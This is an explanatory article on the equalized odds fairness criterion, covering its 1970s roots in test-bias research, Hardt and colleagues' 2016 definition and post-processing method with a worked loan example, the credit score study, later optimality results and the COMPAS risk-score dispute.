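# Equalized odds: the definition, its approximate versions and the measured fairness gap

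## Error rates by group, and how test theorists compared them before 2016

Equalized odds is a criterion of fairness between groups for systems that make decisions about people, such as software that approves or refuses loans, or test scores that decide who gets into a college. It holds when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each decision, whatever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro named it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), but psychologists who studied entrance and hiring tests had written down the same condition in 1976. Both versions start from a count of people by the decision they got and the decision they deserved.

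### Four kinds of result

A classifier is a rule that takes some facts about a person, such as income and credit history, and returns a decision, written Ŷ. For a lender, Ŷ = 1 means approval and Ŷ = 0 means refusal. The true outcome, Y, is the thing the lender would like to know and has to guess: Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Y = 0 for one who would default. The protected attribute, A, records membership in a group that has reason to worry about discrimination, by race or sex for instance. (The letter A on its own always means the attribute. The two groups in the example below are "group A" and "group B".)

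Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a loan. Each decision is right or wrong in one of two ways.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 52 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 120 | 28 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 80 | 12 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 108 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 200 |

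"Positive" describes the decision, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the decision matched the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that this convention can mislead in lending, because many analysts code default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Here a positive is always an approval.

The example also assumes that the lender knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Real lenders never find this out, so in practice filling in the two "refused" rows requires some other source of evidence.

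Several rates follow from the counts, and they differ mainly in what goes in the denominator.

| Rate | Share of | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all applicants who would repay | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 80/200 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | would-be repayers who get approval | 480/600 = 0.80 | 52/80 = 0.65 |
| False positive rate | would-be defaulters who get approval | 80/400 = 0.20 | 12/120 = 0.10 |
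| Approval rate | all applicants who get approval | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 64/200 = 0.32 |
| Positive predictive value | approved applicants who repay | 480/560 = 0.857 | 52/64 = 0.8125 |
| Accuracy | all applicants who get the right decision | 800/1,000 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |

The classifier is 80% accurate in both groups (last row), but an applicant who would repay has a 20% chance of refusal in group A and a 35% chance in group B. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over repayers and defaulters in proportion to their numbers. The average is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.80 in group A and 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.80 in group B. In group B, higher accuracy on defaulters, who are more numerous, offsets lower accuracy on repayers.

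All of these figures are exact if the 1,200 applicants are everyone the classifier will ever judge. Usually they are only a sample, and then 0.65 is only an estimate from 80 cases. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979) showed how much such estimates can vary by chance alone. Lewis worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had to defend its selection of air traffic controllers. She generated batches of 1,000 imaginary test-takers and labelled 100 in each batch at random as the minority, so the test was equally fair to both groups by construction. Even so, the majority's true positive rate ranged from 0.86 to 1.20 times the minority's.

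### Demographic parity and two objections to it

Deleting the group attribute from the data is the simplest way to hide a group difference, but it mostly fails because other features carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues point out that many details in a browsing history, each nearly useless alone, together identify a person's sex quite well. A fairness test therefore has to look at the decisions themselves.

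Demographic parity is the most direct test of this kind. It asks for the same approval rate in every group:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group A} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group B}

The lender fails the condition because its selection rates are 0.56 for group A and 0.32 for group B. US employment rules contain a looser version of the condition. The 1978 federal guidelines, which Lewis had to work with, say that a selection procedure has an adverse impact if any racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Group B's rate is 57% of group A's, so an employer with these figures would have had to show that its procedure was fair.

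A serious argument for parity is that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is on offer. Parity is also easy to handle mathematically, which Barocas and colleagues suspect explains some of its popularity. But its definition does not involve Y, which leads to two difficulties.

One problem with parity is that a lender can satisfy it with careless selection. Suppose the lender keeps its decisions in group A and matches the 56% rate in group B by choosing 112 of the 200 applicants at random. About 45 will repay and about 67 will default. Parity holds exactly, but 60% of group B's borrowers default, compared with 14% of group A's, and the lender has given group B a bad credit record. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) called the malicious version of this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also gave a milder case from hiring, where auditors count a firm's interviews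 with minority candidates and the firm meets the count without much effort to invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues observe that this can happen without bad intent, because a model with little training data on one group will tend to select carelessly from that group.

Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender that knew who would repay would approve only those people, who make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. To restore parity, it would have to refuse 200 good borrowers in group A, approve 40 people in group B who are certain to default, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues thought that a predictor that simply reports the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

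This second objection is weaker if the recorded outcome Y is itself a product of unequal treatment. If group B defaults more because lenders charge it more, for example, a perfect prediction of Y reproduces that treatment, and a defender of parity can reasonably reject the objection. The first objection doesn't have this weakness, because it shows a group faring badly under parity by any standard.

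Comparing people with the same Y, repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters, removes both difficulties. A perfect predictor always passes this comparison, and the comparison reveals a lottery in one group.

### Fair selection in the 1970s

Test theorists were comparing error rates by group decades before 2016. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work back to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment and federally funded education and so raised questions about the fairness of entrance and hiring tests. The work resembles the later machine-learning literature. A test score corresponds to the classifier's score, the cutoff turns it into a decision, and later grades or job performance are the true outcome.

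Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in the 1960s. She considered a test biased against a group if a single straight line, fitted to everyone's test scores and college grades, consistently predicted grades that were too low for members of that group. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Critics objected that it did not account for false positive and false negative rates, which can differ between groups with different base rates even when one line fits both.

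Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. For the lender, the ratio is 560/600 = 0.93 in group A and 64/80 = 0.80 in group B, so by this standard group B gets too few loans. The standard takes base rates into account, and a perfect predictor meets it. But the lottery can meet it too, because the formula uses only totals. Approving 75 people at random in group B would bring its ratio to 0.94. Lewis warned of this problem, writing that a selector could meet Thorndike's standard while admitting people with "vastly different probabilities of success".

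Nancy Cole, then at the American College Testing Program, closed it in 1973. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, asked for equal selection rates among those who would succeed. In her notation X is the test score, X₁ and X₂ are the cutoffs for the two groups, and Yₚ is the level of performance that counts as success:

Pr₁{X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ} = Pr₂{X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ}

This is equality of true positive rates, and she named it the equal opportunity model. The lender fails it, with 0.80 against 0.65.

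Cole argued for the model on the grounds that the institution, rather than the applicants, should bear the consequences of a bad test. Institutions usually predicted each applicant's performance and selected those with the highest predictions. If the test predicts poorly in one group, its members' predictions bunch around the group's average, so few of them reach a high cutoff and the institution rejects many who would have done well. In one of Cole's worked cases, this practice selected no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could have succeeded. Equal opportunity instead requires the institution to select the same share of future successes from each group. A poor test scatters these applicants widely over the score range, so the institution has to lower that group's cutoff to reach the required share. It must then select "more, not fewer" people from the group whose performance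 it predicts least well, which gives it a reason to find a better test. Hardt and colleagues later defended their own criterion in nearly the same way.

In another of Cole's cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given score predicts the same performance in either group, but minority applicants score lower on average, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants.

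| | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Under the second rule, 32% of the applicants in each group who would succeed if selected get a place. This requires a minority cutoff 0.83 standard deviations below the majority cutoff. Minority applicants who score between the two cutoffs are selected, while majority applicants with the same scores and the same predicted performance are rejected. Thorndike had already written that judging fairness by individuals' predicted performance and judging it by group results "will always be in conflict", at least when the groups differ. Cole sided with the potentially successful applicant, most firmly where the selecting institution is public. She considered the institution's loss modest, since in the worst of her five cases the share of selected people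 who succeed dropped from 88% to 81%.

Credit for the equal-true-positive-rate model is a little unclear. Lewis attributes it to Richard Darlington, who in 1971 restated the competing definitions as correlations between group, score and outcome. One of his definitions requires that the score have no remaining correlation with group once the outcome is accounted for. Cole acknowledged in a footnote that her model satisfies this definition but claimed a different rationale. Darlington also proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions contradict each other unless the test is perfect or the outcome is uncorrelated with group.

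Also in 1973, Robert Linn described a criterion of equal positive predictive value, though he did not recommend it. The lender's figures are 0.857 in group A and 0.8125 in group B, so approved applicants from group B are less likely to repay. On the same counts, the lender is too strict with group B by Cole's standard but, if anything, too lenient by the one Linn described.

Cole's criterion also places no condition on people who would fail. The lender could satisfy it by approving 12 more good borrowers in group B, which would raise that group's true positive rate to 0.80, whether it also approved 5 more defaulters or 100. In a 1976 special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate, so this requirement is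 equalized odds.

They didn't recommend it. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, they believed that both conditions could hold only if base rates were also equal. The loan example shows that this is wrong. If the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, it approves 480 repayers and 80 defaulters in group A, and 64 repayers and 24 defaulters in group B. Both conditions then hold, even though the base rates are 0.60 and 0.40.

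Research on quantitative definitions of test fairness mostly stopped after that issue. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity criteria with an explicit weighing of social harms and benefits. Others in the field had concluded that each definition involved a value judgment that statistics could not settle, and courts and legislators did not settle it either. Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of work had "not supplied any analyses to unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness".

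## The 2016 definition and how a classifier can be adjusted to meet it

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues, working in machine learning, arrived at equalized odds, the condition Petersen and Novick had declined to recommend forty years earlier. They defined it in a form that covers more than yes/no decisions and showed how to adjust an existing classifier to meet it. For the loan example, the adjustment is simple enough to do by hand.

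### Independence given the outcome

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its decision Ŷ and the group A are independent conditional on the true outcome Y. This means that among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's group gives no information about the decision. For example, applicants who would repay a loan must have the same chance of approval in every group, and the same holds for applicants who would default. Overall approval rates can still differ between groups, but only if the groups have different shares of repayers and defaulters.

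In symbols, for every group a, outcome y and decision ŷ:

Pr{Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y} = Pr{Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y}

The right-hand side doesn't mention the group, so the left-hand side must have the same value in all groups. For yes/no decisions it is enough to check ŷ = 1, because the chances of approval and refusal add up to one. That leaves one equation for each outcome:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = 1} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = 1}

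Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = 0} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = 0}

Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both groups. The loan classifier meets neither condition, because its true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.65 and its false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.10.

The same definition applies when there are more than two groups, outcomes or decisions. With five groups, all five must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If Y has three values (repayment on time, late repayment, default) and the lender has three kinds of offer, each group has six independent rates, two for each outcome, and all six must match across groups. If Y is continuous, such as the amount repaid, the decisions must have the same distribution in every group at each value of Y. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on the binary case, which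 they consider to contain the main difficulties.

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. But a lender that approves everyone also satisfies it, with both rates at 1, as does one that refuses everyone or runs a lottery giving every applicant the same chance. Equalized odds therefore doesn't distinguish a good classifier from a useless one, so choosing a good one also requires some measure of how serious the errors are.

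Equalized odds requires accuracy to be equal across groups among repayers, and separately among defaulters. A group's overall accuracy also depends on its base rate, which is how the loan classifier could be 80% accurate in both groups and still fail equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' statement that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

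The criterion can be checked using only the frequency of each combination of decision, group and outcome. For the lender, the eight counts in the loan table are enough. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion oblivious because it does not depend on the applicants' features or the inner workings of the model. Outsiders can therefore check a proprietary score without seeing its formula. The 2016 paper assumes that the frequencies are known exactly, with no sampling error.

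### Equal opportunity and the other names

Often one of the two outcomes gives a person a claim to something. For example, people who would repay a loan have a claim to one. It is less obvious that people who would default have a claim to the same chance of getting one by mistake, whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues therefore also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for Y = 1. Cole had proposed the same condition in 1973. Equal opportunity restricts the choice of classifier less than equalized odds does, so the best classifier it allows is at least as good for the decision maker and usually better.

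The stronger condition, equalized odds, has several other names. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call it separation in their textbook. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses "error-rate balance", and Cruz and Hardt (2023) use "error rate parity" in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors named the violation, using "disparate mistreatment" for cases where a classifier's error rates differ between groups. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also list predictive equality, the counterpart of equal opportunity that requires only equal false positive rates.

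### Scores and ROC curves

Most lenders start from a score R, such as a credit score, and approve applicants whose score is above some threshold t. A score satisfies equalized odds if R and A are independent given Y. If it does, so does every classifier that applies a single threshold to it. Darlington's 1971 condition was similar but required only zero correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

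A score is usually pictured with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for each threshold. When the threshold is above everyone's score, the lender approves nobody and is at the bottom left corner, (0, 0). As the threshold drops, the point moves up and to the right, until the lender approves everybody at (1, 1). A useless score gives the diagonal between those corners, because repayers and defaulters pass any threshold equally often. The more the curve bulges towards the top left, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters.

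Each group has its own curve. For group a it consists of the points

C_a(t) = (Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = 0}, Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = 1})

and the score satisfies equalized odds exactly when all groups are at the same point for every threshold t. Hardt and colleagues call these identical ROC curves.

A single threshold can violate equalized odds even when both groups have the same curve. Suppose a score ranks people equally well in both groups but gives everyone in group B 50 points too few. The curves coincide, but a threshold of 600 in group B corresponds to 650 in group A, so any single threshold treats the groups differently. The lender can fix this completely by setting group B's threshold 50 points lower. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching. This is the easy case, because a fixed threshold for each group satisfies equalized odds without making anyone's decisions less accurate.

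When the curves differ in shape, the score is better at telling repayers from defaulters in one group than in the other, and no shift can remove that difference.

### Adjusting a yes/no classifier

The method in the 2016 paper is a form of post-processing, which means it changes a trained model's decisions without retraining the model or using the applicants' features again. The lender needs data on outcomes and groups once, to calculate the adjustment. After that, it needs only the model's decision and the applicant's group.

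The simplest case is a model that only says yes or no. Any adjustment then comes down to two numbers for each group: p, the chance of approving someone the model approves, and q, the chance of approving someone the model refuses. The new rates are

new true positive rate = p × (old true positive rate) + q × (1 − old true positive rate)

new false positive rate = p × (old false positive rate) + q × (1 − old false positive rate)

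Setting p and q each to 0 or 1 gives the four corners of a parallelogram for each group. With both at 0, the lender refuses everyone in the group, which puts the group at (0, 0). With both at 1, it approves everyone, which puts the group at (1, 1). With p = 1 and q = 0, it follows the model, which puts group A at (0.20, 0.80) and group B at (0.10, 0.65). With p = 0 and q = 1, it reverses the model's recommendations, which puts group A at (0.80, 0.20) and group B at (0.90, 0.35). All other values of p and q fill in the parallelogram, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no adjustment of this kind can get outside it.

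Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the point has to lie in both parallelograms. Their overlap has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), one good corner at the upper left, and a mirror image of that corner at the lower right. The good corner is where the left edge of group A's region crosses the top edge of group B's:

true positive rate = 4 × (false positive rate)

true positive rate = 0.65 + (0.35/0.90) × (false positive rate − 0.10)

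The solution is a false positive rate of 11/65, or 0.169, and a true positive rate of 44/65, or 0.677.

Choosing among the points in the overlap requires a loss function, which assigns a cost to each kind of error. If the lender simply wants the fewest errors, the number to minimize is 520 × (false positive rate) + 680 × (1 − true positive rate), since the 1,200 applicants include 520 defaulters and 680 repayers. A formula like this always has its minimum at a corner. Refusing everyone produces 680 errors, approving everyone 520, and the good corner about 308. (The mirror-image corner produces 892.)

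In group A, the good corner lies 11/13 of the way from "refuse everyone" to "follow the model", so the lender approves 11/13 of the people the model approves and refuses everyone else. In group B, it lies 1/13 of the way from "follow the model" to "approve everyone", so the lender approves everyone the model approves, plus 1/13 of the people the model rejects.

The best p and q can be computed without drawing the picture, even with more groups or other costs. Each group has its own p and q, so two groups give four unknowns. The two rate equations and the expected loss are all linear in these unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, a standard type that software solves almost instantly.

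The same method gives the best classifier under equal opportunity, which only requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate. That classifier keeps the model's decisions for group A and approves 3/7 of the people the model refuses in group B.

| | Original model | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.677 |
| True positive rate, group B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.677 |
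| False positive rate, group A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.169 |
| False positive rate, group B | 0.10 | 0.486 | 0.169 |
| Expected errors, group A | 200 | 200 | 262 |
| Expected errors, group B | 40 | 74 | 46 |
| Expected errors, total | 240 | 274 | 308 |

Meeting equalized odds increases the errors in both groups. Accuracy falls from 80% to 74% in group A and 77% in group B. Group A loses about 86 approvals, 74 of which would have gone to people who repay. Group B gains about 10, of which only 2 go to people who repay. The chance of a loan for a group B applicant who would repay rises only from 65% to 67.7%, so nearly all of the gap between repayers in the two groups closes because fewer repayers in group A get loans.

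Under equal opportunity, 12 more repayers in group B get loans, but so do about 46 more defaulters, and nearly half of that group's borrowers now default. Much of this happens because the model outputs only approve or refuse, so the lender has to pick at random among the 136 refused applicants. With a score, it could have started with those who came closest to approval.

The best point also depends on the cost of each kind of error. If an approved defaulter costs the lender more than about 5.2 times as much as a refused repayer, the cheapest common point in the loan example is (0, 0), where the lender satisfies equalized odds by refusing every applicant.

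### Adjusting a score, and the coin flips

With a score, the lender can choose any point on each group's ROC curve by setting a separate threshold for that group. Separate thresholds are enough to meet equal opportunity. The lender picks a true positive rate and finds the threshold in each group that produces it. The total cost is a convex function of the chosen rate (it has a single valley), so a simple search finds the rate with the lowest cost.

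Equalized odds is harder to meet because both rates have to match, and the groups' curves might cross only at the two useless endpoints. Even if they cross elsewhere, that point may be a bad trade-off between the two kinds of error. The lender therefore has to move the better-predicted group below its curve by randomizing some decisions about that group.

Suppose a threshold of 700 gives group A a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 0.50, and a threshold of 600 gives 0.25 and 0.90. The lender approves everyone in group A above 700, refuses everyone below 600, and flips a fair coin for each applicant in between. The resulting rates are halfway between the two pairs, at 0.15 and 0.70. A single threshold of 650 might give 0.15 and 0.77, which is better for the lender and for the applicants who would repay. But if the highest true positive rate group B can reach at that false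 positive rate is 0.70, equalized odds limits group A to 0.70 as well.

The lender can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal by using a weighted coin flip to choose between two thresholds. Equalized odds allows only the points that lie below every group's curve. The best of these points form a new curve, which follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate, once the lender has used coin flips to smooth out any dents in the groups' curves. Adding another group can lower this new curve but never raise it, so even a small group can determine the error rates for everyone if the score predicts that group badly.

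People may object to a lender that decides their applications partly at random. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) argues that a randomized classifier looks capricious if everyone gets a single draw, and that people can exploit it if they get several. In the loan example, an applicant in group B whom the model refuses still has a 1/13 chance of approval, so someone who applies 13 times has about a 65% chance of being approved at least once. The lender could prevent this by keeping each applicant's first draw on file, but two applicants with the same score and group might still get different answers for no reason that either could find out.

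Allowing the groups' rates to differ slightly can remove the need for randomness. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equalized odds requires randomized decisions, but if the rates may differ by up to 0.05, every group's rates can lie on the edge of its own region, where fixed thresholds are enough.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which they treat as FICO scores, a type that US lenders widely use. The scores range from 300 to 850. The outcome was default, meaning failure to pay a debt for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. The outcome covers every account that TransUnion knew about, so it doesn't depend on whether one particular lender approved the applicant. This avoids much of the problem of not knowing whether refused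 applicants would have defaulted.

The study assumes a lender that makes money on borrowers with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. That figure corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, and it makes approving a defaulter 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as refusing a non-defaulter. The lender picks the most profitable thresholds allowed under each of five rules.

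| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets each group's threshold where 82% of people in that group don't default | 100% |
| Race blind | Sets one threshold for all, where 82% of people overall don't default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Sets thresholds so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Uses two thresholds per group, with coin flips in between | 80.2% |
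| Demographic parity | Sets thresholds so that equal shares of each group qualify | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost no profit, but it leaves black non-defaulters much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reverses this difference and costs 30.2% of the profit, while equal opportunity costs 7.2%.

Equalized odds costs the lender 19.8% of the maximum profit, well over twice as much as equal opportunity. The difference arises because the score predicts default more accurately for white people than for the other three groups, as the ROC curves show. Those groups include Asians, who did well under the profit-maximizing rule. Equal opportunity still lets the lender use the extra accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalized odds rules this out because it would make loans harder to get for white defaulters than for defaulters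 from other groups, so the lender has to classify everyone about as badly as the group it classifies worst. As a result, it also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in all four groups.

These percentages aren't estimates of what the rules would cost a real bank, because they are based on default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, the chances are 18% and roughly 2%, respectively. Hardt and colleagues chose the more common event because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. The order of the rules is more informative than the exact figures. The advantage of equal opportunity over equalized odds follows from the definitions, since any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity.

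### Is it enough to adjust the decisions afterwards?

Hardt and colleagues prove that building fairness into the training can't do better than post-processing if the model's score is good enough. This holds even though training can use all of the applicants' features, while post-processing can use only what the model's output contains.

The theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal score, which is the true probability that Y = 1 given everything known about a person, including the group. For any loss function, post-processing this score can produce a classifier that satisfies equalized odds and performs at least as well as any other classifier that does, however that classifier uses the features. The same holds for equal opportunity and every other oblivious criterion.

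The proof starts with any fair classifier that uses all the features and replaces it with a randomized procedure. When an applicant from group B with a score of 0.7 arrives, the procedure picks a random person from group B with the same score, runs the classifier on that person's features, and gives the applicant the result. This counts as post-processing because it needs only the applicant's score and group. The two people may have very different features, but each has a 70% chance of repaying, and once the score and group are known, the features contain no further information about repayment. The procedure therefore approves repayers and defaulters in each group at the same rates as the original classifier, and has the same expected loss. The procedure is impractical, but it proves that discarding the features does not raise the lowest expected loss a fair classifier can achieve.

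Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a second theorem covers scores that are close to them. Among people who share a group and a true outcome, the share above a given threshold may differ between the actual score and the Bayes-optimal one. If the largest such difference, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome, is d, and no single error has a loss greater than 1, then post-processing the actual score gives an expected loss within 2√2 × d of the best possible under equalized odds. For example, if d is 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 0.028 above the best possible.

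Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed how badly an adjusted classifier can perform without such a score. (Srebro is an author of both papers.) In their example, Y is 1 for half the population, and the only feature, X, is also 0 or 1. The group A matches Y with probability 1 − ε, and X matches Y with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is below 1/4. X and A are independent given Y.

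Take ε = 0.1, so that the group A predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time and the feature X 80% of the time. When they disagree, the group is more likely to be correct, so the most accurate yes/no classifier ignores X and approves exactly the people with A = 1. It is wrong in 10% of cases, and its true and false positive rates are both 1 in one group and both 0 in the other, which are the largest possible gaps.

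Post-processing can't make this classifier both fair and accurate. All four corners of each group's parallelogram fall on (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the region shrinks to the diagonal, where the lender's decisions are no better than random guesses. The best corrected classifier has a loss of 0.5. Yet approving exactly the people with X = 1 would satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and its loss would be only 2ε, or 0.2.

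This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because a yes/no decision is not a probability. The Bayes-optimal score for ε = 0.1 has four values:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.027 | 0.308 |
| A = 1 | 0.692 | 0.973 |

Thresholds of 0.2 for the group with A = 0 and 0.8 for the group with A = 1 approve exactly the people with X = 1, which gives the good fair classifier. Rounding the score to yes or no before the correction removed the information needed to construct this classifier.

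In practice, post-processing should be applied to probabilities and never to final decisions. But a second example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that it can fail even when the output is a number. They restrict the model to a linear formula that can use only one feature, and train it to predict Y with the smallest squared error. The model picks the group, again because the group predicts slightly better, and the corrected version is a constant with a squared error of 0.25. A fair model of the same kind, based on X, would have had an error of 2ε − 4ε², which is 0.16 for ε = 0.1. The correction fails because the restriction had already made the model drop X. This problem is harder to avoid, since every model learned from limited data has some restriction of this sort. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that, in general, fairness has to be imposed during training.

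Cruz and Hardt tested whether real models behave like this by training 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them drawn from a US Census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. The models in the main experiments came from 20 methods, which used four standard learning algorithms alone and in combination with five techniques that build fairness into the data or the training. On each task, they took the most accurate model, post-processed it to every level of fairness, and compared the results with all the other models. The post-processed model matched or beat every one of them, within the margin of error.

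Many earlier papers had reported improvements over post-processing. Cruz and Hardt attribute these results to two mistakes in the comparisons. Researchers often required exact equality from post-processing but allowed a gap in their own method. They also often started from different underlying models, so a method could appear better at achieving fairness because its underlying model was better. To correct for the second mistake, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every fair model by removing the fairness constraint and choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy. They then ranked the models by that accuracy.

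Cruz and Hardt found no sign of the 2017 counterexamples in these data. They suggest that methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produce scores close to the true probabilities on tables of this kind. That seems plausible, but the result might not carry over to images or text, which they didn't test. Hardt has an obvious interest in his own method, though he and Cruz published their code and detailed results. However, on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate starting model came from a fairness technique, so those techniques may still help find better scores even if they aren't needed to equalize error rates.

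### Later work on the best fair classifier

The optimality theorem shows that the best fair classifier is an adjustment of the Bayes-optimal score, but it doesn't give a formula for that adjustment. It also assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group when making the decision, which privacy rules or anti-discrimination law may prevent.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the most accurate classifier without constraints and ask which decisions to flip. Flipping the decision for someone with a 55% chance of repaying a loan reduces expected accuracy by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. For someone with a 95% chance, the loss is 0.90. Each flip also moves the groups' rates closer together or further apart. They divide this effect by the loss of accuracy and call the result a bias score. Equalized odds involves two such scores per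 person, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate, and the optimal rule flips decisions according to a weighted combination of the two. The rule uses a probability of group membership that a model estimates from the other features, so nobody's actual group has to be known.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives explicit thresholds for each group, both for exact fairness and for any permitted gap. It also proves that, for criteria that compare a single rate across groups, such as equal opportunity, each further reduction of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

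Their formula for equalized odds probably holds only when the groups' ROC curves are close enough to each other. It gives each group one fixed threshold whenever the scores are continuous and the permitted gap is above zero, and a single threshold always puts a group on its ROC curve. But if one group's curve lies far below the other's, the best fair classifier should have to keep the better-predicted group below its own curve. In 2025, Jiang and Dobriban returned to the geometric approach and mixed several thresholds at random within each group. They chose the mixture that changes the fewest of the original model's decisions, which limits the number of people whose result depends on chance.

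## The dispute over risk scores in 2016 and 2017, and the conflict with equal predictive value

Much of the argument over equal error rates has been about criminal courts. Many US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and Northpointe's COMPAS is one of the most popular of these tools. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, based on its error rates. Northpointe replied that its ratings predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants. Both were roughly right about the numbers. Within a year, researchers had proved that an imperfect score generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

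### What ProPublica and Northpointe measured

The figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 defendants. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more (the software's "medium" and "high" categories) as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is not quite the same as a new crime.

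Here, Y = 1 means that a defendant reoffends, and Ŷ = 1 means that the defendant is rated higher risk. A false positive is therefore someone who would not have reoffended but is rated higher risk. That rating makes the defendant look dangerous to the judge and can lead to jail, whereas a false positive for a loan applicant was in the applicant's favor.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
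| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended despite a low rating | 35.0% | 28.8% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk rating. COMPAS misses equalized odds by about 20 percentage points on each rate. Some critics thought a cutoff of 5 was too low, but a higher cutoff doesn't help much. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

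In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It relies on predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values. ProPublica's own counts largely support parity, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended. The groups differ slightly more for low ratings. Whether a four-point difference counts as parity depends on how much difference one accepts. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies a statistical test to the COMPAS predictive values and reaches different verdicts depending on the tolerance chosen in advance.

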